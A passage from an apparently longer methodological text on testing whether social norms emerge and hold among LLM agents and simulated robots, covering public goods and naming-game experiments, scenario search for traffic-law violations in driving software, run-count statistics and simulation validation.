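| Partner choice, to the bare game | +0.81* | +0.83* | +0.16 | +0.47* |

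The question was the only addition that significantly raised contributions with all four models. It was meant as a measurement, but it also acts as a treatment because the program puts each agent's answers into its prompt for the next round. An agent that called 8 points acceptable therefore rereads that answer just before it decides how much to give.

Asking the question also changes the measured effect of discussion. With GPT-4o-mini, discussion alone raised contributions by 2.33 points. If the comparisons share the same baseline, the question and discussion together raised them by only 0.58 + 0.96 = 1.54 points. For each of the other three models, the corresponding sum is also lower than the effect of discussion alone. The question may therefore have reduced contributions in groups that talk, and a tester who always asks it would underestimate the effect of discussion.

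This problem is easy to avoid with language-model agents. The tester can copy an agent's prompt and memory, question the copy and discard the answer, so the original never sees the exchange. Comparing groups whose answers are discarded with groups whose answers are returned to them would show how much of the effect comes from agents reading their own answers.

The agents' answers converged. Muralidharan and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation across agents, comparing the first three rounds with the last three. With the question alone, it fell from 0.74 to 0.32 for typical contributions and from 0.84 to 0.49 for acceptable ones. With discussion as well, it ended at 0.10 for typical contributions and 0.32 for acceptable ones. Agents agreed more about what others do than about what they ought to do. Some of this difference arises because the agents had just read a list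 of their group's contributions when they reported what was typical.

Agents also tended to move their next contribution towards their expectations. By the main estimate, an agent that gave 4 points but considered 7 acceptable would give about 0.6 points more in the next round, if its empirical expectation was also 4. The agent could read the 7 in its prompt, which weakens this evidence. In the main analysis, normative expectations predict the change better than empirical ones (0.21 against 0.17 points for each point of difference), but the estimates in the appendix are 0.18 and 0.19, so it's unclear which predicts it better.

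### What discussion and partner choice do

In the early rounds, 23 per cent of the discussion messages proposed a different contribution from the first one suggested. By the last rounds, fewer than 5 per cent did. The share that recommended keeping contributions at the same level rose from 74 to 95 per cent. Discussion therefore began partly as negotiation and ended as agreement to keep contributions the same, which helps to explain why it made them more stable but did not always raise them.

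Partner choice depends on the ratings, from −1 to 1, that agents give their groupmates after each round. These ratings strengthen or weaken the ties between agents. Well-regarded agents are more likely to start the next groups, and their own ties influence who joins them. A bad rating changes a tie four times as much as an equally strong good one.

Agents that gave less than their groupmates got worse ratings, and agents with weaker ties had fewer chances to start a group. But partner choice barely made agents more generous. Low contributors corrected their behaviour much more when the group could talk. Fewer than 1 per cent of agents were excluded.

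With each of four somewhat larger models, including GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1-70B, the question still raised contributions, by between 0.58 and 3.15 points. But the extra correction from discussion shrank from 0.39 to 0.05 on the same scale and was no longer clearly different from zero, so a tester can't assume that discussion will correct free-riders in every population of agents.

### Disturbing an established norm

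A group may keep contributing only because nothing has given it a reason to stop. To test this, Muralidharan and colleagues replaced four randomly chosen agents at round 10 or round 20 and continued for five more rounds. The replacements' prompts described contributions of 1 or 2 points as normal and fair.

The gap between the newcomers and the others nearly closed within five rounds after the replacement at round 20, but some of it remained after the replacement at round 10. Muralidharan and colleagues infer that a norm becomes more resilient as it becomes more established. Replacing the best-regarded agents instead of random ones produced a similar but less steady pattern.

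In groups without discussion, contributions fell sharply, while normative expectations fell less and recovered more easily. A tester who measured only contributions might have concluded that the norm had gone, although the agents' reported expectations still supported it. The agents may still have believed in contributing but no longer trusted the others to do it. Comparing their empirical expectations before and after the replacement would help to check this.

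The disturbance was rather gentle, because the newcomers' prompts also invited them to adjust to what their new group did and expected. Their adaptation shows that the group could absorb newcomers with different habits, but not that it could withstand agents that refuse to adapt.

The whole experiment has other limits. It uses one game, and the main results come from small models. The expectations are self-reports, which Muralidharan and colleagues say are not direct evidence of what the models represent internally. The standard prompt also gives each agent a tendency to cooperate and an instruction to consider what the group seems to expect.

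With this guidance removed, adding all three mechanisms lowered Llama's contributions by 3.77 points in the last five rounds. Another prompt described the tendency in words instead of a number. None of the eight comparisons, which covered both alternative prompts on four models, showed a significant increase. Each comparison had only five runs per condition, so moderate effects could have been missed, but the results clearly depend on the prompt's wording.

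### Conventions and committed minorities

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tests established behaviour with agents that never adapt. The experiment is a naming game in which two agents meet at random and each picks a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt contains its last five encounters but doesn't mention that the agent belongs to a larger group.

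Populations of 24 agents settled on a single letter with all four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama). Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The design fixed the payoffs, the memory and the list of letters, but not the winning letter, which varied from run to run.

This is a convention, meaning a pattern that everybody expects where several alternatives would do equally well. Empirical expectations and self-interest are enough to sustain it, without normative expectations. Suppose the only letters are Q and M, and an agent expects its next partner to choose M with probability *p*. Choosing M earns 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50 points on average, and choosing Q earns 100 − 150*p*, so M is better whenever *p* is above one half. In a single round of the public goods game, by contrast, no belief about the others makes contributing profitable.

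Some letters became the norm more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time and Q 49.2 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. By the third encounter, it chose M 56.3 per cent of the time.

The bias comes from how the model responds to past failures. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85 per cent of cases, but an agent with the mirror-image history chose Q in only 45 per cent. As more agents used M, it produced more matches, which reinforced it further. Testing one agent without a memory would miss this bias.

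Flint Ashery and colleagues tried to disturb an established convention by adding a committed minority, agents that always choose the other letter. They counted the convention as overturned once 95 per cent of the last 3*N* encounters were matches, where *N* is the number of agents. With 24 agents, this means at least 69 matches in the last 72 encounters.

The committed minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 to 67 per cent with Llama 2. Llama 3 was tested in a population of 48, where 2 per cent is a single agent. Conventions that tended to win from a fresh start took a larger minority to overturn, and Llama 3.1 abandoned its weaker convention without any committed agents. Experiments with people support a threshold of about 25 per cent. Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five, which probably made their conventions easier to overturn,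 so the range doesn't reflect the models alone.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether anything emerged. They point to a rule in the simulation code that reduces an agent's stock of names to the last one that matched, which makes further matches on that name more likely. They also argue that the models may have learned from their training data how such games end. When they described the game to fourteen models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

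In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the updating rule is a standard part of the naming game and works only within a pair. Different pairs can settle on different names, so agreement across the population still needs explaining. They also asked models whether the game was against one opponent or a population, and the models always chose one opponent. If each agent had stuck to its first successful letter, as the models recommended, the population would have stayed divided. Agents following a script for keeping the winning letter also would not have switched to a minority's letter.

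The reply is convincing about the choice of letter and the reversals, since the fact that such games converge isn't enough to predict which letter will win. It is less convincing about convergence itself, which is unsurprising when agents earn points for matching and can read their recent rounds. The reversals don't show a norm either. An agent that has met five committed agents in a row has no record left of a partner using the old letter, so it may switch just to match its partners, without any sense of breaking a rule.

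### Norms that an architecture helps to create

CRSEC builds in much more. Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, designed it for language-model agents and named it after its modules:

- Creation and Representation lets norm entrepreneurs write personal norms and store them in a database.
- Spreading makes agents look for behaviour that conflicts with their norms, decide whether to talk about it, and identify norms in what they hear and see.
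- Evaluation rejects duplicate or contradictory norms and combines similar ones.
- Compliance puts an agent's norms into the prompts for its plans and actions.

Ren and colleagues placed ten agents, three of them norm entrepreneurs, in a simulated café for two days. They repeated the experiment five times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each run cost more than 500 dollars and took about a week. Norms against smoking indoors, against noise and in favour of tipping emerged in every run. By the end of the second day, all the agents had accepted and were following the first two.

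The agents' published descriptions show how far each norm had to spread:

| Norm | Agents whose description favoured it at the start | Result in five runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No smoking indoors | 7 of 10 | emerged every time |
| Quiet in public | 5 of 10 | emerged every time |
| Tipping after meals | 5 of 10 | emerged every time |

The smoking ban is weak evidence of emergence. Seven agents disliked smoking before the run began, which would be enough to pass some of the published thresholds. The prompt for entrepreneurs to create norms uses a ban on indoor smoking as its example and gives it the highest possible importance score. Another prompt instructs entrepreneurs to start a conversation whenever they notice a conflict with their norms.

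Tipping is more informative because the agents began evenly divided. If both outcomes had been equally likely, tipping would have won all five runs only about 3 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues credit the entrepreneurs, two of whom favoured tipping. The model might also lean towards tipping because of its training. Repeating the café simulation with two entrepreneurs who oppose tipping would help separate these explanations.

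The best evidence that an agent acquired a norm is the behavior of Carlos, a smoker. After two other agents objected to his smoking, he added the ban to his own norms. On the second day he complied and reminded another smoker of the rule. The architecture prompts agents to look for violations, so his reminder wasn't entirely spontaneous, but it shows that the norm changed how he treated others as well as how he behaved. The experiment shows that CRSEC can spread a norm from a few committed agents to agents who initially opposed it. Testing whether the agents would develop norms without CRSEC would require runs with its modules switched off.

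### A procedure for the tester

The tester can begin by measuring how often the robots give way to loaded ones. Before the run, the tester should record the minimum share of encounters in which they must give way, how long that share must last, and the share expected by chance. The tester should also put robots that have never met through the same situations separately. If they give way too, the group didn't create the habit. The tester can also move the shelves so that waiting no longer saves time, and see whether the robots still wait.

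Next, the tester measures what the agents expect. With language-model agents, the tester can question copies and then discard them. The questions should cover what others do, what one ought to do and what others would think of a violation. Robots that learn from rewards can't answer questions, so the tester has to infer their expectations from behavior, such as whether an approaching robot slows down before the other one has moved. The classifiers in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, which learn to predict the group's disapproval, are a rough substitute for normative expectations.

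To see how the robots respond to a violation, the tester can add a scripted robot that pushes ahead without a load. In a second run, that robot should push ahead with a load, which the norm allows. If the others block it in both runs, they may only be trying to get through first. If they block it only when it is unloaded, and lose time by doing so, this is good evidence of enforcement.

Finally, the tester replaces some of the robots, once with newcomers that can adapt and once with robots that never give way. The tester should vary the share of robots replaced and keep measuring expectations as well as behaviour. An undisturbed copy of the run, starting from the same moment, shows what would have changed without the replacements.

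| Behaviour | Expectations | Response to a violation | After the disturbance | Conclusion supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the same in agents that have never met | may match without any contact | varies | varies | the habit comes from training or the prompt |
| shared only while it pays | no agreement on what one ought to do | none | follows the payoffs | self-interest |
| shared | about typical behaviour at most | others copy the violator | drifts towards the newcomers | imitation |
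| shared, but different from run to run | about typical behaviour | the violator loses by not matching, and nobody punishes it | holds until enough partners change | convention |
| shared even when it costs something | about typical and proper behaviour | agents object or punish, even at a cost | newcomers adapt, and behaviour recovers | social norm |
| rare | about proper behaviour only | objections with little effect | compliance stays low | a standard that the group endorses but doesn't follow |

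Real results may not match any one row exactly. The robots might punish violators and agree about who should go first, but permanently stop giving way after the tester replaces four of them. If this happens whichever four the tester replaces, the norm existed but was fragile. If it happens only when the four include the robots that did most of the blocking, the norm depended on a few enforcers.

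## Choosing scenarios, populations and the number of runs

Suppose the warehouse robots leave the aisle in time on 85 per cent of their visits. This figure alone doesn't show whether the norm had any effect, because the robots might have left in time without it. The tester needs a baseline to compare it with.

### Conditions to compare

The tester can give the same robots the same jobs under five conditions. The monitor records every visit in each condition. The percentages here are invented.

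| Condition | What the robots face | Visits that end in time (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No norm | no limit and no penalties | 40 |
| Norm stated, sanctions off | the limit is in their programs or prompts, but no penalty follows | 60 |
| Norm stated, sanctions on | the limit and the penalty | 85 |
| Norm hidden, sanctions on | they have to infer the limit from penalties and from other robots | 65 |
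| Norm regimented | a floor controller drives them out in time | 100 |

Stating the norm adds 20 percentage points to compliance (60 − 40), and sanctions add another 25 (85 − 60). Having to discover the norm lowers compliance by 20 points (85 − 65). The regimented condition shows what the norm would achieve if all robots complied, but not how willingly they comply. For example, full compliance with the original ten-step limit cut the number of jobs by a third, so making robots more obedient under that limit would make things worse.

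Balke and colleagues mention an early comparison between a simulated society with a "finder-keeper" norm and one without it. *NormGym* compares hidden and stated norms for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its norm-blind condition uses only a route planner, so the results don't show how often the model would break a norm it had never heard of.

Each comparison should change only one thing. Stating the norm in a prompt also makes the prompt longer and draws attention to the aisle, so the no-norm prompt could include an equally long sentence about the colour of the floor. "Sanctions off" can mean removing the penalty, the sentence that threatens it, or both. Switching the penalty off after robots have learned under sanctions measures how long their habits last, while training them without it from the start shows whether they would have formed those habits at all.

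### Who else is in the aisle

A norm that works among obedient robots may fail in other company. A test campaign should therefore include several populations:

- **All compliant.** Every alarm is false, and any loss of throughput is a cost of the norm itself.
- **Mixed.** Some robots always comply, some weigh the penalty against the gain, and some make mistakes. This is usually the closest to normal operation.
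- **Free riders.** Some overstay while relying on the others to be punctual. Others comply but never report a violation, which weakens enforcement without adding a single violation of their own.
- **Wrongful sanctioners.** These robots report others that have done nothing wrong.
- **Coordinated violators.** Two robots might confirm each other's invented breakdowns, for example.
- **Agents from another developer.** They may follow different conventions, and the tested robots shouldn't have met them in training. It is best to use several developers' agents, since one may be unusual.

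Wrongful sanctions can remove the reason to comply even if the group still catches most violators. Suppose overstaying saves a robot 20 steps and a penalty adds 50. If the group penalises 80 per cent of overstays and 10 per cent of compliant visits, the expected penalty is 40 steps for overstaying and 5 for complying. The difference of 35 steps is more than the 20 saved, so the robot does better by complying. If false reports raise the share of compliant visits penalised to 50 per cent, the expected penalty for complying rises to 25 steps. The difference is then only 15 steps, which is less than the robot saves by overstaying.

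To measure the effect of coordination, the tester can compare the coordinated violators with an equal number of agents that break the norm independently. Otherwise the result mixes the effect of coordination with the effect of having more violators.

### Looking for the point of collapse

The share of violators matters as well as their type, and compliance may not fall gradually as this share rises. In another invented warehouse, five of the twenty robots stop complying when more than 3 others violate the norm, another five when more than 8 do, and the other ten when more than 13 do. The tester replaces some of the last ten with robots scripted to violate the norm.

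With three scripted violators, no other robot changes its behaviour and compliance is 85 per cent. Adding a fourth makes the first five robots stop complying, which brings the number of violators to nine. The next five then stop, making fourteen, and so do the remaining six, so compliance falls to zero.

A tester could start with 0, 5 and 10 scripted violators and then try the numbers in between. Near the point of collapse, the report should show the individual runs as well as the average. If half the runs end at 85 per cent and half at zero, no run ends near the average of 42.5 per cent. The tester could also remove the scripted violators afterwards to see whether compliance returns, which in this example it would not. The share of early supporters can be varied too. In work that Balke and colleagues describe, a norm entrepreneur recommends its norm to a chosen percentage of the population,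 such as 50 per cent, which affects how established the norm becomes.

The network of contacts can matter as much as the number of violators. For example, twenty robots might form a ring in which each sees only its two neighbours and breaks the norm if both of them do. Four scripted violators placed side by side or spaced evenly around the ring convert no other robots, so compliance is 80 per cent. If the four occupy every second place along one stretch, they convert the three robots between them and compliance falls to 65 per cent. A tester who always places violators at random will see a mixture of such results without knowing why they differ.

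### Searching for failures

Even with the population fixed, the number of possible scenarios is enormous. Random sampling is the right way to estimate how often the norm fails, but it finds rare failures slowly. If one scenario in a thousand leads to a violation, the tester needs about 3,000 random runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

A search can choose the next scenario using the margin, which is the number of steps a robot has remaining when it exits the aisle. In the invented example below, the limit is ten steps and the tester varies the robot's load and battery charge.

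| Run | How the search chose it | Load (kg) | Battery (%) | Steps in the aisle | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | at random | 10 | 80 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | at random | 60 | 70 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | at random | 20 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | at random | 15 | 90 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | load from run 2, battery from run 3 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | run 5 with small changes | 70 | 25 | 11 | −1 |

The robot complies in all four random runs, so a yes-or-no verdict would not help the search choose between them. The margin shows that runs 2 and 3 came closer to a violation. Combining these runs gives the robot both a heavy load and a weak battery, which together slow it much more than either does alone. A small further change then produces a violation. This search is a simple genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the most promising candidates, combines them and alters the results.

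The search can get stuck where no small change lowers the margin, so it should keep adding some random scenarios. Some norms, such as an obligation to take on a task, have no useful margin. For an organisation's roles and obligations, Gonçalves and colleagues instead choose tests that cover either every path through their model or the transitions between its states.

A campaign needs a separate set of random runs to estimate how often the robots break the norm. The search was designed to find violations, so finding one in six runs doesn't mean that the robots break the norm a sixth of the time.

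### A search for broken traffic laws

In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of search to driverless cars. They tested versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator. They could express 57 of the 60 relevant provisions in China's traffic regulations in a form of signal temporal logic, but could test only 24. Many of the others needed something the simulator's maps lacked, such as a railway crossing.

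One law can be broken in several ways. At a yellow light, a car should drive on if it has already reached the stop line and stop if it can still do so safely. Hesitating at the line and rushing towards it are different violations with different causes. Sun and colleagues' program derives these possibilities from the formulas, and it produced 82 ways of breaking the testable laws.

Each search starts with 20 random scenarios and adds 20 generations of 20, for a total of 420 tests. For each way of breaking a law that the program hasn't yet found, it keeps the scenario that came closest. It then combines these scenarios and changes the weather, the time of day, and the positions, speeds and types of the other road users.

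Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws. It sometimes rushed through yellow lights and sometimes hesitated at them until it crossed on red. It drove fast in heavy rain and fog, and it misjudged its distance to a large turning vehicle while overtaking. Some violations were only inefficient, such as standing still at a green light. Accidents also occurred in 173 tests, 77 with Apollo 5.0 and 96 with 6.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the increase to a deep-learning model that made version 6.0 drive more aggressively.

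To see whether the guidance helped, they compared the search with 420 purely random tests and ran each method four times. The table shows how many of the 82 ways each method found on average.

| Traffic situation | Apollo version | Guided search | Random tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-junction with traffic lights | 5.0 | 23.5 | 21.25 |
| T-junction with traffic lights | 6.0 | 25 | 21.25 |
| Overtaking slow or stationary cars | 5.0 | 16.25 | 14.75 |
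| Overtaking slow or stationary cars | 6.0 | 25 | 20.25 |
| Intersection with traffic lights | 5.0 | 24.5 | 23.75 |
| Intersection with traffic lights | 6.0 | 23.5 | 18.75 |

The guided search found more ways every time, but only about three more on average. At the T-junction with Apollo 6.0, the guided runs found between 21 and 27 ways and the random runs between 15 and 26, so comparing one run of each could have favoured the random tests.

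### How many violations were real faults

Sun and colleagues reran the tests behind each issue at least three times to check that the issue was reproducible. They accept that some problems may still come from the simulator, such as delays in its communication with Apollo. The verdicts also depend on how they made vague laws precise. For example, they required a car at the stop line to move within two time steps, a number that doesn't appear in the law. They also gave Apollo the true positions of other road users, so the tests couldn't reveal faults in how it detects them.

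They did not report how many of the 173 accidents were Apollo's fault. This matters because a test can record many violations that the tested car did not cause. In *DynNPC*, Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024) cite a study that generated 1,109 violations in 240 hours, all caused by other vehicles. Typically, another car hit the stationary test car from behind or cut in too late for anyone to brake.

Many search tools fix the other cars' routes before the run starts, so those cars can't respond to what the tested car does. In Lu and colleagues' own tool, DynNPC, the other cars choose their manoeuvres during the run, obey traffic lights, and by default keep at least 30 metres away when they change lanes or brake in front of the tested car. They compared it with four older tools on Apollo 8.0, running each for 12 hours, five times over. These are the averages for a straight road:

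| Tool | Violations reported | Caused by the tested car | Share (%) | Distinct failure patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AV-Fuzzer | 245.8 | 36.6 | 14.9 | 4.8 |
| AutoFuzz | 160.6 | 27.6 | 17.2 | 3.0 |
| CRISCO | 138.4 | 67.4 | 48.7 | 6.6 |
| BehAVExplor | 101.8 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 10.2 |
| DynNPC | 190.2 | 153.4 | 80.7 | 11.8 |

AV-Fuzzer reported the most violations but found fewer than half as many distinct failure patterns as BehAVExplor, which reported the fewest violations. To assign blame, Lu and colleagues used a diagnosis tool based on a language model, a tool that analyses the causes of collisions, and manual checks, so these numbers contain some errors of judgement. The numbers can't be applied to the accidents in *LawBreaker*, but its scenarios also specify the other cars' routes in advance, so some of its accidents may have the same explanation.

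The aisle search could go wrong in the same way. If it controls the other robots, it may just learn to drive one into the tested robot's path. A robot should cope with others that break the rules, but it cannot avoid every violation they cause. The tester should therefore check whether the robot could have satisfied the norm by acting differently and set aside the violations where it could not. The rest should be grouped by cause, since a hundred overstays with a weak battery and a heavy load may need only one repair.

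Newer searches cover more laws in less time. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each law into a description of the scene in which a car would break it. Its search method, SLaFE, then steers the car towards the area where its presence would be a violation, and shares promising scenes between similar laws. With three hours of computing time for each method, SLaFE made Apollo 7.0 break all ten selected Chinese and American laws. VioHawk, an earlier tool, made it break nine, and LawBreaker two.

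SLaFE took an average of 5.1 minutes per law and VioHawk 9.0, excluding the law on which VioHawk failed. SLaFE's times for individual laws are less informative because each counts only the minutes since its previous discovery. The results table gives a single time for each method and law, with no measure of spread over repeated runs.

*ROMAN* (2026) tested 81 clauses of Chinese traffic law in the simulator CARLA and reports violations of all of them. Such totals measure how well a search finds violations, not how often a car would break the law in ordinary traffic. *Natural Adversaries* (2024) restricts the search to the placement of roadside objects. It still found one violation that LawBreaker had missed, and that violation can't be blamed on a reckless background driver created for the test.

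### How many runs are enough

Suppose the tester has repaired the faults and then sees no violation in 300 random, independent runs. The true violation rate could still be above zero. If the rate per run is *p*, the chance of seeing no violation is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.01, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound is 3 divided by the number of runs:

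| Runs without a violation | Upper 95% bound on the violation rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The rule applies to runs, not to the decisions within them. Agents in the same run share a history and react to one another, so if one robot overstays, the others are more likely to overstay too. A run with 240 decisions therefore contains much less information than 240 runs with one decision each.

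The loss can be calculated. Let every decision have variance σ², and let any two decisions in the same run have correlation ρ. The sum of *m* decisions has *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the run's average:

σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / *m*

Averaging over *k* independent runs divides this by *k*. The average of *n* independent decisions has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent decisions that would be equally informative:

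*n* = *km* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The public goods experiment of Muralidharan and colleagues had ten runs per condition. In each run, 12 agents played 20 rounds, making 240 decisions. If the correlation between decisions in the same run were 0.5, an illustrative value, the 2,400 decisions in a condition would carry as much information as 2,400 / (1 + 239 × 0.5), or about 20, independent decisions. For a compliance rate near 50 per cent, the margin of error would then be about 22 percentage points, compared with 2 points if all 2,400 decisions were treated as independent.

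Longer runs barely increase the equivalent number of independent decisions. Even with 480 decisions per run, it is still about 20, because it cannot exceed *k*/ρ. Doubling the number of runs to 20 raises it to about 40.

Muralidharan and colleagues allow for this by grouping the errors by run. Ten groups is a small number for this method, so they repeated the analysis with two other statistical methods and reached the same conclusions. They also planned five comparisons for each model and used a stricter significance test for them. With five independent comparisons and the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 23 per cent. A 1 per cent threshold for each comparison keeps that chance below 5 per cent.

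A simpler approach is to calculate one average per run and analyse only those averages. If they have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the tester needs about 16 runs of each of two conditions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between them. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the tester needs about 63 runs of each. The tester can roughly estimate the standard deviation from a few pilot runs.

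The same reasoning applies to benchmark scores. Claude Opus 5's 55.3 per cent in *NormGym* comes from 150 café runs, three for each of 50 norms. If all 150 were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be

1.96 × √(0.553 × 0.447 / 150) ≈ 0.08,

or 8 points either way. But the three runs for each norm use the same learned guess. If their correlation is 0.5, the variance doubles, since 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2, and the interval widens to about 11 points either way. GPT-5.6 Sol's 44.0 per cent is right at its lower edge. The two models faced the same norms, so a better comparison would calculate the difference between them for each norm and then analyse the 50 differences.

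These numbers limit how many combinations a tester can afford. Five conditions, six populations, four shares of violators and three networks make 360 combinations, and 16 runs of each make 5,760 runs. At $5 a run, the price of a GovSim run with GPT-4o in 2024, they would cost $28,800. The tester could instead compare all five conditions in the mixed population, and try the other populations only with the norm stated and sanctions on. A few runs of each remaining combination would show which are worth testing further.

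### Seeds, prompts and versions

A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. Using the same list of seeds in every condition gives the robots the same jobs and arrival times, which usually makes differences between conditions easier to detect. The simulator should draw jobs and robots' decisions from separate sequences, because otherwise one extra decision by a robot can change every later job. The tester should choose the seeds in advance and report results for all of them.

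A seed fixes the simulator's random choices, but it may not fix the output of a language model that runs on a provider's servers. The tester therefore has to repeat runs even when the seeds and prompts are identical.

Results also vary with prompt wording. Muralidharan and colleagues' results changed noticeably with their prompts, so a hundred runs with one wording mainly measure the effect of that wording. The formula for correlated decisions applies here too, with wordings in place of runs. If runs with the same wording have a correlation of 0.2, five wordings with 20 runs each give about as much information as 21 independent runs, while 20 wordings with five runs each give about as much as 56.

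Software versions need the same care. Liu and colleagues report their language model (GPT-4o-mini), its temperature (0.2), the versions of Apollo and LGSVL, and the hardware, and they publish their code. But a model's name may cover several dated versions, so it is better to record the exact one. Simulators can also become unavailable. LGSVL's online service is no longer maintained, so Lu and colleagues had to use a local copy. They also moved their tool to CARLA, which showed that it could work in a second simulator.

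### Keeping the test separate from the tuning

Developers who adjust their agents until the test goes well will overestimate them. If they try 20 prompts that all have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and run each one 50 times, the best prompt will score about 63 per cent on average through luck alone. They should choose the prompt on one set of scenarios and measure it on another with different norms or layouts, because changing only the seed in a familiar café is a weak test. The fine-tuning experiment in *NormGym* was stricter, since it tested models only on norms that they hadn't trained on.

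Failures found by a search cause a similar problem. The search selected those scenarios because the old version of the robots' software failed in them, so a new version may pass them all and still have just as many faults elsewhere. The old failures are useful for checking that a repair works, but to compare the versions, the tester has to run a fresh search on each with the same budget.

### What to publish

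To repeat a test, other researchers need more than the final percentages. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) released its generated runs, the measurements from them, and recordings and analysis of the problems it found in Apollo. Sun and colleagues published their source code, the formulas for the laws and videos of the violations.

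For a norm-governed system, a complete release would contain:

- the norm in words and the code that checks it;
- the simulator, its settings and all the seeds;
- the tested agents and the background agents, or their exact model versions, with every prompt and setting;
- the logs of every run, including crashed runs and the reasons for excluding any;
- the number of prompts, settings and scenarios tried before the final test;
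- the analysis code, with the intervals calculated by run.

The logs should include every reply from a language model, so that others can apply different checks to the recorded behaviour even after the provider withdraws the model and nobody can repeat the runs. Published scenarios may end up in the training data of later models, so the tester should keep some scenarios private and, in their place, publish the program that generates others of the same kind.

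## Checking the simulation against the real setting

A tester can run the warehouse robots' software in the simulation, so nobody has to guess how the robots decide. Everything else needs a model, including the floor, the sensors and the workers who step into the aisle. In a simulation of road traffic, most of the population is human, and people's response to a norm is usually the least certain part of the model.

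The simulation only has to resemble the real setting in the respects that matter for its purpose. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) takes a standard called operational validity from Sargent. This standard requires a simulation's output to have "the accuracy required for the model's intended purpose" over the conditions in which people will use the simulation. If a simulation's compliance rates are off by three percentage points, it can still show whether a penalty halves the number of overstays, but it is too inaccurate to help a manager choose between two penalties whose effects differ by one point.

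### Explaining and predicting

Some simulations, such as Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, are meant to explain. In Schelling's model, households move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and segregated districts form. The model shows that such preferences are enough to produce segregation, but not that they produced it in any actual city. Larooij and Törnberg note that critics have other explanations, such as structural racism and red-lining, the refusal of banks to lend in certain districts.

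The finding that a fifty-step penalty has no effect on a robot that queues for 190 steps is an explanation of this kind. It holds in any warehouse where the queue outlasts the penalty, and people can use it without measuring driving times to the second. By contrast, "a fine of 70 euros will make 80 of these 100 drivers slow down" is a prediction about particular drivers and requires data about them.

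An explanatory simulation has to be simple enough for a reader to trace the outcome back to its cause, while a predictive one can be as complicated as the data justify. Larooij and Törnberg argue that simulations built on language models currently do both jobs badly, because the agents are too opaque for explanation and too loosely tied to data for prediction. They suggest using such simulations to develop ideas at an early stage.

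### What each kind of check supports

The easiest check is to have someone who knows the setting watch a run. A warehouse manager will notice immediately if simulated workers walk through shelves or robots never wait for the slow door. But nobody can tell by eye whether compliance should be 85 or 90 per cent. Inspection is even less reliable when the simulated people talk, because fluent conversation is convincing even when real people would act differently.

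Calibration means adjusting the unknown numbers in a simulation until its output matches data. Suppose a real site records overstays on 15 per cent of visits. The tester could reproduce this by making every robot careless 15 per cent of the time, or by making 30 per cent of the robots careless half the time. Either version produces the right figure, but its mechanism may still be wrong. The more numbers the tester can adjust, the weaker the evidence a good fit provides for the mechanism. The data must also come from the real setting. Gürcan and colleagues allow a tester to compare a simulation with values that its developer specified, but that comparison can only verify that the program works as specified.

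Matching several patterns with the same settings is harder than matching one. The tester might require the simulation to reproduce the rate of overstays, their lengths, the share of robots that overstay repeatedly and how the queue grows during the day. Each pattern rules out some of the settings that fit the others. Ecologists call this pattern-oriented modelling. It works best when the patterns measure different things. Queue length and waiting time, for example, measure nearly the same thing.

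Predicting data the builders didn't use is stronger evidence still. Larooij and Törnberg describe a shopping simulation whose builders gave each agent part of a real customer's Amazon purchase history, then checked the agent's choices against the rest. But data withheld from the same conditions test the simulation only under those conditions. If the warehouse penalty was fifty steps throughout, a correct prediction for the withheld weeks is little evidence that the simulation would be right about a penalty of a hundred. The most useful test for a norm is to predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it.

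For every numerical check, the tester should decide in advance how close counts as a match. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because with few runs even a large difference may not be significant. An equivalence test accepts a match only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within a stated margin. If the margin is 5 points and the simulation is off by 2, an interval of 10 points either side of that difference fails the test, while 2 points either side passes.

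### One compliance rate, two populations

In model A, each of twenty robots complies on 90 per cent of its visits to the aisle. In model B, eighteen robots always comply and two never do. Both models show 90 per cent compliance, and so, let us say, does the real warehouse. The manager now wants to exclude every robot that the monitor catches twice. If the monitor catches every violation and the robots don't change their behaviour, the two models give these average results:

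| Visits per robot | Robots excluded in A | Compliance of the rest in A | Robots excluded in B | Compliance of the rest in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
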